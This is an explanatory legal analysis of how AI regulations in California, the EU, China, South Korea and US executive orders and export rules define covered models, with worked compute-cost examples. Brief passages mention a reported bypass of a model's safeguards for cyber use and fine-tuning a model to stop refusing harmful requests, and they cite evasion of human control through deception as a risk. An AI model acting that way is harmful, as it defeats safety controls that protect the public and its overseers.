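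China went further a year earlier. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels on text as well as images, audio and video. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tag posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. The "suspected" tag applies when the hidden label is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, so the system doesn't depend entirely on labels surviving. South Korea also has a labelling duty.

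| | California, as amended by SB 1000 | EU, Article 50 | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In application since | August 2026; amended September 2026 | August 2026 | September 2025 |
| Minimum size for generators | None | None | None |
| Text | No marking | Machine-readable marking | Visible and hidden labels |
| Visible label | Not required | Required for deepfakes and some published text | Required for most content |
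| Platforms | Must look for marks and show results from 2027 | No duty in this article | Must check for hidden labels and tag posts |

None of the three uses a compute threshold. According to GitHub, the EU is more lenient with open-source developers because its code of practice on marking accepts a notice about good practice in a model's documentation. GitHub asked California to accept such a notice too.

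### Disclosure about training data

AB 2013, which California enacted in 2024, also applies to generative systems of any size, but it concerns training data rather than output. Since 1 January 2026, a developer that makes a generative system available to Californians has had to post a summary of the data used to train it. The summary covers points such as where the data came from, whether any of it is copyrighted or includes personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law covers systems released as far back as January 2022 but exempts a few, such as those whose only purpose is security.

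The developer has to write the summary once and update it for each substantial modification, whether the system then produces ten outputs or ten billion. Text generators have the same duty as image generators. Here is how four imaginary systems compare under California's laws:

| System | AI Transparency Act: marks on output | AB 2013: data summary | SB 53: frontier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text-only chatbot, 200 users, 10^22 operations | No | Yes | No |
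| Image generator that a hobbyist fine-tuned and published | Yes | Yes | No |
| Video app, 50 million users, 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lab's internal research model, 3 × 10^26 operations | No | No | Yes |

Going without a threshold is easier to defend in AB 2013 than it would be in the AI Transparency Act. Under AB 2013, a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model has to describe only the fine-tuning data, which may be a folder of 400 pictures, and can do that in a paragraph. Complying with the AI Transparency Act would be harder, because even the largest companies haven't found a way to make a hidden mark survive in every image their programs make.

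## Definitions in executive orders and export rules

A legislature can put duties on almost anyone, but a US president acting by executive order has much less reach. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so it binds a company only where Congress has already given an agency power over that company. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that most regulations also need an existing statute behind them. For example, a president can order the Commerce Department to publish safety advice for AI labs, but the department can fine labs for ignoring it only if a statute allows the fine.

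Presidents use orders anyway because they are quick. The next president can cancel them just as quickly.

### Two definitions in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its definitions section, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), describes a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is a term from export control for things with both civilian and military uses. A model had to meet all of these conditions:

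- broad training data, and training that "generally" uses self-supervision
- at least tens of billions of parameters
- usefulness across a wide range of contexts
- high performance, or the potential for it after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added filters to block dangerous uses. Both versions of the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act have a similar clause.

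A developer can count parameters, but it can't look up whether someone "could easily" modify its model into a competent hacker, and before training it can only guess. For the duty to report to the government, Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and to update them regularly. Until it did, these numbers applied:

- for most models, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training
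- for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations
- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, from machines in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second

The order needed both definitions because they did different jobs. The description told agencies what the president was worried about. They could use it for work that didn't require a precise boundary, such as writing guidelines for testing dual-use models or consulting the public about models with open weights. The numbers told a company whether it had to file a report. The two could give opposite answers, as these invented models show:

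| Model | Fits the description? | Over the reporting threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot model, 70 billion parameters, 2 × 10^25 operations, excellent at hacking | Yes | No |
| Chatbot model, 400 billion parameters, 1.5 × 10^26 operations, no dangerous skills even after modification | No | Yes |
| Protein model, 5 billion parameters, 3 × 10^23 operations on biological sequences | No | Yes |

The protein model fails to meet the description on two counts, since its data are narrow and it has too few parameters. Only the lower threshold in the reporting rules would have covered it. That threshold also covered much smaller organisations. At $1.50 per H100 chip-hour and 50% utilisation, 10^23 operations cost about $84,000, which a university department could afford.

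The cluster threshold affected very few owners. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers or about half as many on 8-bit numbers, and the order didn't specify the precision. Two linked data centres with 40,000 chips each would not have counted at either precision, because the machines had to be in one place.

### The statutes behind the reports

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to require these reports. The order accordingly presents reporting as a way to verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Companies had to tell the government about any current or planned training of dual-use models, who held the models' weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests,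 in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of large clusters had to report their location and computing power.

None of this required a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, a company only had to share the results of relevant tests it had chosen to run. Collecting information is a fairly modest use of a law about defence supplies, and a ban on training would have been much harder to justify under it.

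The interim threshold, like the FRONTIER bill, refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Planned operations presumably counted too, since companies also had to report planned training.

Biden also used the 10^26 threshold under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. An emergency over cyberattacks from abroad was already in force. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with such attacks. The interim test for these models required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the 10^20 standard.

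The interim test covered a model only if it met both the threshold for training operations and the threshold for cluster speed. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a model outside the test by renting 16,000 H100s and running them at 50% utilisation for 147 days. The training would use just over 10^26 operations, enough to meet the operations threshold, but the cluster's top speed on 16-bit numbers is less than a fifth of the speed threshold.

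### What became of 10^26

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations and would have required quarterly reports. It had not adopted the rule when President Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

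The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, along with both definitions and the plan for cloud companies. It did not repeal any statute, so a later president could try to impose similar requirements under the same statutes while they remain in force.

The Center for Data Innovation identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26 operations. Biden's order had been revoked a month earlier, so while it was in force, its main threshold could only have applied to models still in development or planning. The Center also sees no strong technical basis for the figure. Biden's staff wrote it as a placeholder, but it is now the main test in three state laws.

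The Commerce Department used the same threshold in export law. In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned advanced chips but also added the weights of certain models to the list of controlled exports. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had already published the weights.

The department had a firmer legal basis for this rule than for the reports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad, and a company can send model weights abroad as a file. The rule controlled the weights themselves, so it did not cover services such as a chatbot running on American servers, which would have sent a user in Brazil answers but no weights.

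Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but took another eighteen months to remove the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, formally deleted it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, the regulations still contained a control on model weights based on 10^26 operations, although it was widely known that the department wouldn't apply it.

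The replacement concerns chips and data centres. Among other things, it requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, because it doesn't regard them as the same kind of threat.

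### The June 2026 order

Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, sets no compute threshold for advanced models. It uses the term "covered frontier model" but leaves the definition to officials. They had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the White House and other agencies.

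The wording is unclear about which determination this is. On a strict reading, the NSA director sets the threshold, and a separate sentence lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. The director presumably decides that too, since the NSA has the tests.

The category is narrower than Biden's description because the tests measure only cyber capabilities. A model that gave expert help with nerve agents but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security.

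Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore run up to this limited release, and the public launch may come later. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

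Suppose a lab wants to give three banks early access on 1 October. It can plan for government access from 1 September, but first it needs to know whether its model is covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for an answer. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so the lab may not learn much about their reasoning. It would also struggle to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and there is no published standard.

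Designation is a burden, but it may also bring a developer some customers. The order directs officials to help hospitals, local utilities and community banks get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The framework is voluntary, so the order needs no statute that binds companies, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

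### Two models named in a letter

Ten days after that order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by letter. It told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

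The June order's ban on licensing didn't prevent this. The ban only stops officials from interpreting that section of the order as granting licensing power, and the department relied on export law. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company, effective immediately, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters are fairly common in the chip trade, where they usually concern sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

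The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow, that a demonstration had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

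The letter's legal basis is doubtful for reasons that come back to definition: the department had to say what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three candidates:

- *The weights.* These fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. A control on them would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly anyone else.
- *Dangerous outputs.* Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include working attack code. They don't obviously cover a recipe or a cover letter, so this can justify a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters can't separate the two.
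- *Access to the running model.* This is what the letter restricted, and it is the hardest to fit into the rules.

The Commerce Department's position on remote access conflicted with its own earlier opinions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

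The department's best answer is probably that access lets foreign labs distil the model, which could eventually give away much of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distilling a model is similarly laborious, so it is hard to see why access that allows it should count as an export.

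The department also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule could support a ban on a Russian spy agency, but it is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The courts may therefore never decide whether access to a model is an export.

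The letter's definition was very narrow because it identified two models by name. Anthropic knew exactly which models it had to switch off, and its other models stayed online. But other developers could not tell from the letter whether their own models might be restricted next. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict models with comparable cyber abilities.

### The unpublished framework

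On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not released the document, the measures it would use or a start date. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework.

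By early September, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers the lawsuit and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. In mid-October, the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, among other things, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

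Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order expressly avoids creating one. The events of June make that description understandable. On the day the department eased the Mythos restrictions, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models first to a small group of partners. It called this a short-term step while it helped to develop the framework. No published rule required OpenAI to agree, but a competitor had just lost its two best models for two weeks.

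### A number or an official's decision

A lab that used 6 × 10^25 operations to train the best hacking model in the world would have had nothing to report under Biden's interim thresholds, even though the model fits his description of a dangerous one. Under Trump's order, the NSA can test the model and designate it. Such a model is plausible because better training methods let developers reach a given capability with much less compute, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The NSA's approach also leaves out some models that Biden's threshold would have covered, such as a large one that excels at translation but can't write working code.

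Officials with good tests can target the danger directly, but they can't easily tell a company whether a rule will cover its model before the company builds it. With a compute threshold, a lab and its investors could compare the lab's plans with 10^26 operations before reserving any chips. The NSA can run its test only on a model that already exists, and outsiders cannot check whether the agency treated two rival labs alike.

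There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Realistic hacking tests may contain unfixed software flaws, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. These reasons justify hiding only the questions, so the government could still publish the kind of ability that matters, the time limit for a decision and the way to contest one. Mayer Brown suggests a similar approach for export law. Once the department knows which technical features concern it, it could add them to an existing temporary category of controlled items, where every developer could read them.

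Secrecy does limited harm while participation is really voluntary, because a lab that dislikes the process can leave. It is much harder to defend once a company has reason to think that leaving could bring an export letter. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress will have to set the standards and procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off. Another executive order can't substitute for a statute, because it can only direct agencies to use powers they already have, and whether export law gives them power over a chatbot's users is still disputed.

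## When a definition reaches the model's maker indirectly

Executive orders affect AI developers through federal agencies. Legislation can also affect a developer it doesn't name, by placing duties on another company that offers the model to the public, licenses it, alters it or hosts it for download. Customers may then ask the developer about its training data, or a website may take its model down, even if the developer has no legal duty of its own.

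| Route | Text | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a service | China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | Whoever serves the public | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| Licensing | California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by SB 1000 | The provider and its licensee | In force since 30 September 2026 |
| Altering a model | European Commission guidelines | A company that changes a model substantially | Published July 2025; not binding |
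| Distilling a model | New York's RAISE Act, first text | Large developers | Deleted in March 2026 |
| Building on a model | H.R. 8094 | The company offering the derived model | Bill |
| Hosting | California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 853 | Sites that offer models for download | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### Rules for whoever offers the service

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. The measures set no threshold for compute, users or revenue. Companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service are exempt.

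Han Kun Law Offices (2023) reads this as leaving out research and internal use. The April 2023 draft was less clear because it referred to "developing" as well as using generative AI products to serve the public. Han Kun's comparison of the two versions, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the final text dropped "developing".

A developer can still be a service provider. Article 22, as translated by Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), includes companies that provide the service through "programmable interfaces", which means APIs. Here is how the rules would apply to an imaginary lab in Hangzhou:

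- It runs its own chatbot for the mainland public. The lab has the provider's duties.
- It sells API access. The lab is probably a provider, though it could argue otherwise if its customers use the model only for internal work, since Article 2 still requires a service to the public.
- It gives its weights to a retailer, which runs them on its own computers as a public shopping assistant. The retailer is the provider and the lab isn't.
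- It serves only customers abroad. The measures don't apply.

This suits a regulator concerned mainly with what the public reads and sees, because a model that nobody outside the lab can use does no harm of that kind. It also gives the authorities a company within their reach. If the retailer's assistant ran on a model trained in California, they could deal with the retailer without needing jurisdiction over the Californian developer.

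But the retailer may struggle to comply. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, and Article 14 requires them to correct illegal output through measures such as further training. A retailer with the weights can retrain the model, but it can't tell from the weights what data the developer used. A retailer with only API access can't find this out either, and it can't retrain the model unless the developer sells that as a service. It can filter the answers and ask the developer for promises in the contract, but a big developer may refuse to give these to a small customer.

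### Licences in California

The licensing rule in California's AI Transparency Act applies when a company licenses its generative system to someone else, who might then switch off the marking of the system's output.

The original rule worked entirely through the contract. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the provider had to require the licensee to keep the marking function, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours if it knew the licensee had removed it. A draft of SB 1000 cut the deadline to 48 hours, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1000 (Becker)*, and a later draft set it at 72.

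GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected to the revocation itself. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that people can safely build on each other's code. A developer that has given everyone permanent permission to use a model can't withdraw that permission from one person to comply with a California statute.

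Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called this argument sophistry. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let anyone who redistributes the software add terms, including a right to terminate. The GPL, the best-known licence that requires modified versions to stay open, already ends automatically for anyone who breaks it. If someone can't obey both the GPL and another legal obligation, version 3 forbids them to distribute the software at all. Kühn also pointed out that the widely used AI systems aren't open source, and that GitHub hadn't named one whose distribution the law would block.

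Kühn is persuasive about what a developer can put in a new licence. The reply works less well for copies already in circulation, because a term added in 2026 doesn't bind somebody who downloaded the model in 2025 under a licence without it. The claim that no affected system is open source also fits ChatGPT better than an image generator that anyone can download under a permissive licence.

The legislature's answer was to make termination optional. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the final text, which compares with the original rule like this:

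| | Original rule | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When granting the licence | Contract must require the licensee to keep the marking function | Provider must tell the licensee about its duties under the Act |
| When the provider knows of a breach | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, either end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the provider revokes the licence | Within 96 hours of receiving a notice, fix the system or stop using and offering it, and tell the provider which |
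| If the licensee does nothing | Attorney general, county or city could seek an injunction and legal fees | Provider must report the licensee to the attorney general |
| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | Expressly none |

The rule applies only when the provider *knows* that an *identifiable* licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies. Suppose the provider of a video generator learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an advertising agency has removed the marking step. The provider has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to act. If it sends a notice at the last moment and the agency receives it at once, the agency has until 9 a.m. the following Monday, 168 hours after the provider learned of the change. Under the original rule, the agency would have lost its licence by Friday morning. If the agency ignores the notice, the provider has to report it, but the Act sets no deadline for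 the report.

The provider can also choose to terminate, a harsher option that oddly has less government enforcement behind it than the gentler one. The duty to stop using the system and the reporting that follows apply to a licensee that "receives a notice". If the provider ends the agency's authorisation instead, this part of the Act does not require the agency to stop, although the original rule did, and the attorney general may never learn of the termination. The provider could presumably sue for unlicensed use, at its own expense.

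WITNESS and GitHub disagree about how much the licensing rule adds. WITNESS, which asked legislators to keep mandatory termination, argued that once a licensee has stripped out the marks, the provider's own compliance protects nobody and termination is the only tool left. GitHub had already argued that anyone who modifies and deploys a system is directly covered. GitHub is right about a licensee that puts its altered generator online, which counts as a provider now that SB 1000 has removed the million-user threshold. WITNESS has a stronger argument if the advertising agency uses the altered generator only in its own office. The agency then offers nothing to the public and isn't a provider, so the licence may be the only way the Act can affect it.

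Even then, the maker of the video generator would first need to find out, and it has no duty to look. Finding out creates work and possibly a quarrel with a paying customer, so a sensible lawyer might advise the maker not to ask.

### The EU's one-third test

When a company trains someone else's model further, it may know things about the result that the original developer doesn't. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat this downstream modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose AI model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is whether the modifier used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

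Take the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. A legal software company fine-tunes the model on 50 billion tokens of contracts and judgments:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 1% of the amount needed, so the software company isn't a provider of the model. To become one, it would need 5 trillion tokens and about $10 million of computing at $1.50 per chip-hour. The same 1.2 × 10^23 operations applied to the 600-million-parameter model from the Commission's annex would be well above the threshold, because a third of that model's original compute is only 4.3 × 10^22.

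The guidelines have a fallback for a modifier that can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it. The modifier uses a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

| Original model | Original compute | A third of it | Fallback if the figure is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
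| Invented model just below the systemic-risk threshold | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 400 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In all of these examples, the fallback is stricter than the limit based on the developer's real figure, and in the middle row it is about 90 times stricter. There, a company could become a provider by spending $28,000 on fine-tuning because the developer wouldn't disclose the figure, but if it knew the figure, it could spend $2.5 million without becoming one. The fallback gives modifiers a good reason to press developers for the figure but gives developers no reason to disclose it.

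Most modifiers that do cross the threshold take on what CSIS describes as light transparency obligations. The AI Act's preamble limits these duties to the modification itself, so a modifier adds information about its own training data to the existing documentation.

However, compute is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. Someone could retrain the 400-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, chosen to make it stop refusing harmful requests. That takes 1.2 × 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold. The Commission could still find the change significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but nobody could tell from the compute figure that it was. Small changes can also add up. If two companies in turn each add a quarter of the original compute, neither exceeds the one-third threshold, but together they increase the model's total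 training compute by half.

### Distilled and derived models

The one-third test doesn't fit distillation, because a distilled model is a new file that contains no part of the original training run. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the RAISE Act. According to Gluck, the version first passed counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

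CSIS thinks the clause was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The clause probably wouldn't have covered anything DeepSeek had made, though. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but DeepSeek built it by training its own V3 model further, and only R1's smaller versions were distilled. Those versions weren't distilled from a frontier model as New York defines it either. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

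The clause had another gap, because the act's duties applied only to companies that exceeded its $100 million spending threshold. A small company that distilled a rival's best model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. The clause would mainly have affected big labs that distilled their own models, which already had to assess the larger originals.

New York deleted the clause in March 2026. CSIS suggests that legislators probably realised another technique might produce small, powerful models without distillation. That is a fair criticism of writing one technique into a statute, but the final act does not replace the clause. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, names no technique and relies on cost alone. It covers a developer that has spent over $5 million on a model's compute and over $100 million on all its models in the past 12 months, so it also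 would not cover a small developer that uses distillation.

H.R. 8094, the federal transparency bill, has a less burdensome rule for derived models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a covered company that builds on another company's model, including through an API, links to the base model's disclosures and reports only its own significant changes. The legal software company from the EU example could link to the base developer's account of its training data and describe only its own contracts and judgments.

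The bill doesn't specify who must provide the missing information if the base model's developer has published nothing. The software company still has to provide information about "each foundation model" it offers, so it might have to summarise training data it has never seen. The FTC could write an exception into its regulations, and would need to do so to spare the company this task.

An open-source base model raises a similar problem. The bill exempts "fully open-source" models, so there may be no disclosure page to link to. A company that fine-tunes such a model and keeps its own version closed probably doesn't inherit the exemption. The company can read the training data and describe them itself if "fully open-source" means that the data are public. If publishing the weights is enough to qualify, the company may have to describe data that nobody outside the original lab has seen.

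### Sites that offer models for download

The original developer of an open-weight model may be anonymous, abroad or no longer in business, but the site offering the file is usually easy to find. From 1 January 2027, California will forbid a "GenAI hosting platform" from knowingly offering a generative system that doesn't place the required marks. The definition covers any website or app that lets a California resident download a generative system's source code or model weights, whether or not anyone pays. It has no minimum size, so it covers a university department's download page as well as GitHub and Hugging Face.

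SB 1000 left the wording of the hosting rule unchanged but made it apply to many more systems. Under the earlier million-user threshold, a host could argue that an obscure image generator wasn't required to mark its output. The rule now covers almost every image, audio or video generator a Californian can download.

The host often can't tell from a model's weights whether a system complies, because the step that attaches an origin record to a picture is often in the separate software that runs the model. If somebody uploads the weights alone, it is unclear whether the "system" on the site places marks. A host could run each model and inspect the output. At a minute per model, one computer would need 69 days to check a site with 100,000 image models, and each new version would need another check.

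The rule, if read literally, would also require hosts to remove text-only models, because they never place a mark. A court would almost certainly limit the rule to systems that produce something to mark.

Because the ban depends on what a host knows, a host that tests nothing is safer than one that tests and finds violations. In practice, most hosts will probably wait for complaints. A complaint about one model may be easy to check, but a host that receives 500 may find it easier to remove all the models, including the compliant ones, than to check each one. The host does have some time to check, because the clause that counts each day as a separate violation names providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but not hosts. The Act doesn't specify whether a host commits one violation per model or one per download.

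### Speech objections and the problem of control

Legislators have another reason to regulate the generator or the file instead of the person who posts a fake. In 2024 California enacted three laws on election deepfakes. One banned distributing certain deceptive material, another required large platforms to remove or label it, and the third required campaigns to disclose their use of AI. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, court proceedings have blocked the first two. A rule that makes a generator attach a hidden origin record doesn't stop anyone from saying anything, so it should be easier to defend.

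Acting through an intermediary does not in itself make a law legally safe, since the blocked platform law also acted through one. It seems to matter more whether the intermediary has to suppress content or only pass on information about it. California's hosting rule is closer to suppression than its marking rule, because it requires a site to take files down.

Intermediaries complain more often about their lack of control. TechNet told the committee that a company selling a generative system to businesses could become liable for content it had "no knowledge of, control over, or intent regarding", and that the draft made model developers police their customers. It asked for duties that apply directly to licensees. The final text partly addresses this through its notice provision and 96-hour limit.

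California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further up the supply chain. According to CSIS, it would have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers and auditors, and required the operators to know their customers. Operators can check who is paying and how many chips they use, but can't tell from this whether the model being trained will be good at designing a virus.

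These rules would work better if the company with the duty also had a right to the information it needs. The EU comes closest, because developers of general-purpose models must give information to the companies that build on them, though this doesn't guarantee that a modifier gets the compute figure for the one-third test. H.R. 8094 provides information through a link. California requires a provider to tell licensees their duties but doesn't require anyone to tell a host whether an uploaded model marks its output. The uploader could declare this in a few seconds, and the host could rely on the declaration unless it knew it was false. The host then wouldn't have to test every file.

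## The same models under different laws

One law can use several triggers, each for a different duty. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with an enforcement decree, the regulation that supplies most of the Act's figures. The Act applies to businesses that develop and provide AI, and to those that offer products or services using AI that others developed. The table follows *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a summary of the final rules by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, with dollar amounts at the exchange rate in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

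| Duty | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Manage safety risks and report to the government | All of these: at least 10^26 operations in training; state-of-the-art AI technology; a risk of broad and serious effects on people's basic rights |
| Appoint a representative in Korea, for companies with no address or office there | Any of these: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($681 million) in the previous year; AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.8 million); an average of at least 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year; a fine for disobeying a corrective order |
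| Tell users about the AI and label its output | Offering a product or service based on generative AI |
| Explain decisions, plan for risks and keep a human in charge | Use in a listed field, such as hiring, lending or health care, with a significant effect on people |

The last row concerns "high-impact AI", which the Act defines by what people use a system for, regardless of the model's size. A small model that ranks job applicants can qualify.

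### Safety duties that may apply to nobody

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the country's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The EU and California had such duties earlier, but neither is a country.

A company under these duties must find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor it for accidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry chose 10^26 partly to match the American figure. But a system must meet all three conditions (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*), and the American laws have no equivalent of the other two.

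Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model qualified. There appears to be no public record of one qualifying since. The compute threshold alone can't easily explain this, because Epoch AI had estimated almost a year earlier that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Either the ministry didn't accept such estimates or it thought Grok 3 failed one of the other conditions.

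According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the minister can order a company that ignores the safety duties to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The fine is at most 30 million won (about $21,000), while 10^26 operations cost around $84 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, so the order to stop is a much more serious threat.

The ministry has promised a grace period for both investigations and fines of at least a year, until at least 22 January 2027. Shin & Kim report that during that time the ministry will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights.

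### Representatives and labels

The representative is a person or company in Korea that the ministry can deal with. It submits the safety results and helps with the duties for high-impact AI. The revenue threshold for AI services is low enough to cover fairly small foreign companies. For example, a service with 120,000 subscribers paying $5 a month would bring in $7.2 million a year.

A foreign lab that offers a very large model to a handful of Korean customers and earns little from AI could still have safety duties without having to appoint a representative. The ministry could require one only after fining the lab for disobeying an order. It would have to deliver both the order and the fine to a company with no address in Korea.

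The labelling rules have no minimum size and cover text. For ordinary output, a company can choose either a label people can see or a mark software can read. A deepfake needs a label that people will clearly recognise. The rules exempt cases where the use of AI is obvious, for example from the product's name, or where a company uses the AI only for internal work.

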